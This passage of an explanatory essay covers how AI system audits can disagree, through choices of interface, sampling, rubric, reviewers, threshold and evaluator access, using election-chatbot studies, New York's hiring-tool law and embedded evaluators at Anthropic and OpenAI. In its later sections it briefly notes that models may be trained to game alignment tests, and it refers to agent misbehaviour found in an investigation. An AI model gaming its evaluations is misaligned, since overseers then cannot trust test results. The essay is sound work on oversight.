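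| The judge's model or prompt | Exact model, prompt and settings | Its scores on gold items, and its error rates on recent conversations |
| The reviewers or their training | Who labelled each item, and under which guidelines | Their accuracy on unannounced gold items, and new labels for some old outputs |

When the shop replaces its judge, it can have both versions grade the same conversations to make the old and new figures comparable. Suppose the old judge flagged 11.9% of May's conversations and the new one flags 14.9% of them. If the new judge also flags 14.9% of June's conversations, the apparent rise from May to June probably comes from the change of judge. The shop should still have people label some of June's conversations, because the new judge may make different mistakes on them.

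The shop has to make this comparison while both versions are available. If a supplier withdraws the old judge or changes it without notice, the shop can't run that version again. The shop can still compare the new judge's scores on gold items with the old judge's saved scores, if it ran the old judge on the same items before the change.

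## Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

Suppose two competent firms audit the electronics shop's assistant in the same month, and one reports that 8% of conversations break policy while the other reports 12%. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. The table shows what a second auditor would report after changing one choice made by a first auditor, who finds the true rate of 8%. Questions about damaged goods again make up 20% of conversations, and the assistant breaks policy in 28% of those and 3% of the rest.

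| What the second auditor does differently | Rate reported |
|---|---:|
| Tests the assistant through a developer interface, where it can't look up the warranty and breaks policy in half of the conversations about damaged goods | 12.4% |
| Samples equal numbers of conversations about damaged goods and about everything else, without reweighting | 15.5% |
| Uses a rubric that also counts vague reassurances, which adds 4% of conversations | 12% |
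| Hires reviewers who notice only 80% of violations | 6.4% |

The verdict also depends on the threshold for a finding. With a rate of 8%, the assistant passes if the threshold is 10% and fails if it is 5%.

Two auditors who make all the same choices can still disagree by chance. If each has reviewers read 400 random conversations, their rates will usually be within about 3.8 percentage points of each other. With a limit of 10%, they will reach opposite verdicts on the assistant about 12% of the time.

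### A dispute over the interface

In October 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven AI chatbots and search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report of the results by the US broadcaster NPR. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated. Claude gave such answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

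McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected to the method because part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a developer interface can lack instructions and tools that a company adds to its own app. The nonprofit's reply answers it well if the web test was large enough. Testers would need about 170 answers from each interface for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from one in three to one in five. With a few dozen web answers, the results could look similar even if the safeguards helped a lot. Putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day would make the comparison more precise.

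The right interface depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Testing the app can show what voters see, while testing the developer interface is more relevant to products that other companies build on the model.

An audit may need more than one account, even when it tests the right app. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who said it was too early for firm conclusions about the chatbots' accuracy or bias and were still working out how to analyse the data. But if answers vary by user, an auditor who asks every question from a single new account will miss that variation.

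### The same answers, counted differently

A rubric can change a result even more than an interface. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Similarly, in the voting test, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

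Comparing the 36% from May with the 13.9% from October can't show whether chatbots improved, because the studies asked different questions, tested different products and used different rubrics.

The number of errors an audit finds also depends on the rule for combining reviewers' labels. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test in which a majority of testers rated about half of the models' responses inaccurate. Suppose three testers each have an even chance of calling a borderline answer inaccurate, independently of one another. The answer will count as an error half the time under a majority rule, seven times in eight if one vote is enough, and once in eight if the testers must be unanimous.

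Auditors can also agree about the overall risk but disagree about whether a system has crossed a particular threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Auditors may also reach the same conclusion for quite different reasons. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report insufficient but accepted its conclusion about risk because other evidence supported it.

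### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the department had examined bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

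The Comptroller and the department applied the same law to the same companies, so sampling can't explain the gap. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures, because its staff had not used their formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. The two bodies may also have used different thresholds, since a "potential" problem needs less proof than a violation for which the city could fine an employer up to $1,500 a day. Still, the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which suggests it saw weaknesses in its work.

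Neither count includes employers who posted no audit. In a press release reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The Comptroller's auditors also tested the complaint route by calling the city's hotline about these tools, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department.

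### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside auditors of the most advanced models may also disagree because the companies give them different access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto publication.

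A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's terms are in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a related statement, and Transluce's are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
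| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and unconfirmed employee statements limit their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected their conclusions |

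OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, have different purposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, where METR can set its own priorities. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It is useful for safety, but an outsider has less reason to treat it as an audit.

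OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' narrow scope and lack of access to the company's internal messages. She says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, who often help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

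### How limits affect a conclusion

Evaluators can draw conclusions only about what they examined. Even if METR found no serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, a smaller run could contain some. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds there. Its public report could therefore be accurate about released models but omit the most worrying result. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so it may reasonably reach a different conclusion from the public.

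This restriction matters because some failures occur before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development.

Redactions prevent readers from checking a conclusion, even if it is right. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't tell which conclusion the evidence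 better supports.

METR had less access for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the result was more open. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication, and Anthropic redacted nothing. A veto can still do harm, since an evaluator who knows about one may write more cautiously. But the comparison suggests that deeper access has a drawback, because the more confidential evidence an evaluator sees, the more of the conclusion may depend on evidence that nobody else can inspect.

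Conversations with employees raise a similar problem. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's remark could therefore change an evaluator's mind without appearing in the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### What law and professional standards require

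Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the required calculations leave little room for judgement. The auditor compares a tool's selection rates or scores across sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so two auditors can calculate the same ratio and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

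More judgement goes into deciding whether the law applies. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's decision. An employer could say that managers treat the score as one factor among many, and someone would have to look at the managers' decisions to check this.

Professional standards make the human role more explicit. ISO's auditing guidelines make a team leader responsible for the audit. The international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than financial statements requires professional judgement and scepticism. It also requires records that would let an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the work understand it. These standards don't specify how many AI outputs a person must read, or whether reviewers may see an LLM judge's verdict before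 reaching their own.

Once it applies, the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Their work resembles that of the shop supervisor who approves large refunds more than an auditor's. The Act deals separately with assessments before a system goes on the market, and providers of many high-risk systems can carry out those assessments themselves.

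Evaluators who work inside AI companies have even less to guide them. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Funding could affect their independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published minimum operating conditions, to document the conditions of its work.

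### Fixed protocols or auditors' discretion

A fixed protocol specifies the questions, rubric, sampling and threshold in advance, so if two auditors follow it and get different results, they have fewer possible causes to investigate. A fixed protocol also makes it harder for a company to get a better result by choosing a lenient auditor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A written procedure helps only if people use it, and in New York the department had a workbook but didn't use it.

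But auditors who follow the same protocol will all miss the problems it doesn't cover. If it has no question about dropped phones, every audit will miss the false warranty promises, and the auditors' agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of alignment.

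Cotra argues for more open-ended work, at least on the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too imprecise to verify cleanly and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Evaluators should form hypotheses and look for varied evidence, as scientists do. The METR and Redwood investigation, in which Cotra took part, depended on this freedom, because no protocol written in advance could have listed what the agents had done.

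When evaluators have discretion, outsiders may be unable to tell a good investigation from a superficial one. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and identify evaluators who are too friendly to companies. The argument is strong, but the redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic show how much it depends on the company's cooperation.

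For a product like the shop's assistant, an auditor can combine the two approaches. The auditor could spend most of the budget on a fixed test that another auditor could repeat, and the rest on following up anything suspicious. The two parts should be reported separately, because counting failures from a targeted search would make the assistant's overall violation rate look too high. The next audit's fixed test can include any new kinds of failure the search finds.

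### A report that another auditor could repeat

To let someone else repeat the work, an audit report would need to include:

- the exact claim under test, and the version, interface, settings, tools and dates
- the questions or sampling rule, including the types of user and anything the auditor left out
- the full rubric, with rulings on difficult cases
- each reviewer's original labels, what the reviewer could see, and how the auditor settled disagreements
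- the threshold for a finding, and whether the auditor chose it before seeing the results
- who paid, what access the company refused, and which conclusions depend on redacted evidence

The auditor may have to withhold some of this to protect customers or trade secrets. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion. Cotra says METR published an account of its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code. Other researchers can therefore assess the reasoning but can't rerun the same analysis.

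With a complete report, a second auditor can repeat the work in stages to find out why two results differ. Recalculating the rate from the original labels exposes errors in arithmetic or weighting. Having new reviewers regrade the same outputs under the same rubric shows how much the result depends on the reviewers. If regrading gives a similar rate but a new test of the system gives a different one, the cause is probably the version, the interface, the sample or chance. The shop's two auditors could start by exchanging 200 conversations and grading them under both rubrics. If the second auditor's rubric adds about 4 percentage points to both sets of results, it explains the gap between 8% and 12%, and the shop has to decide which rubric reflects its policy.
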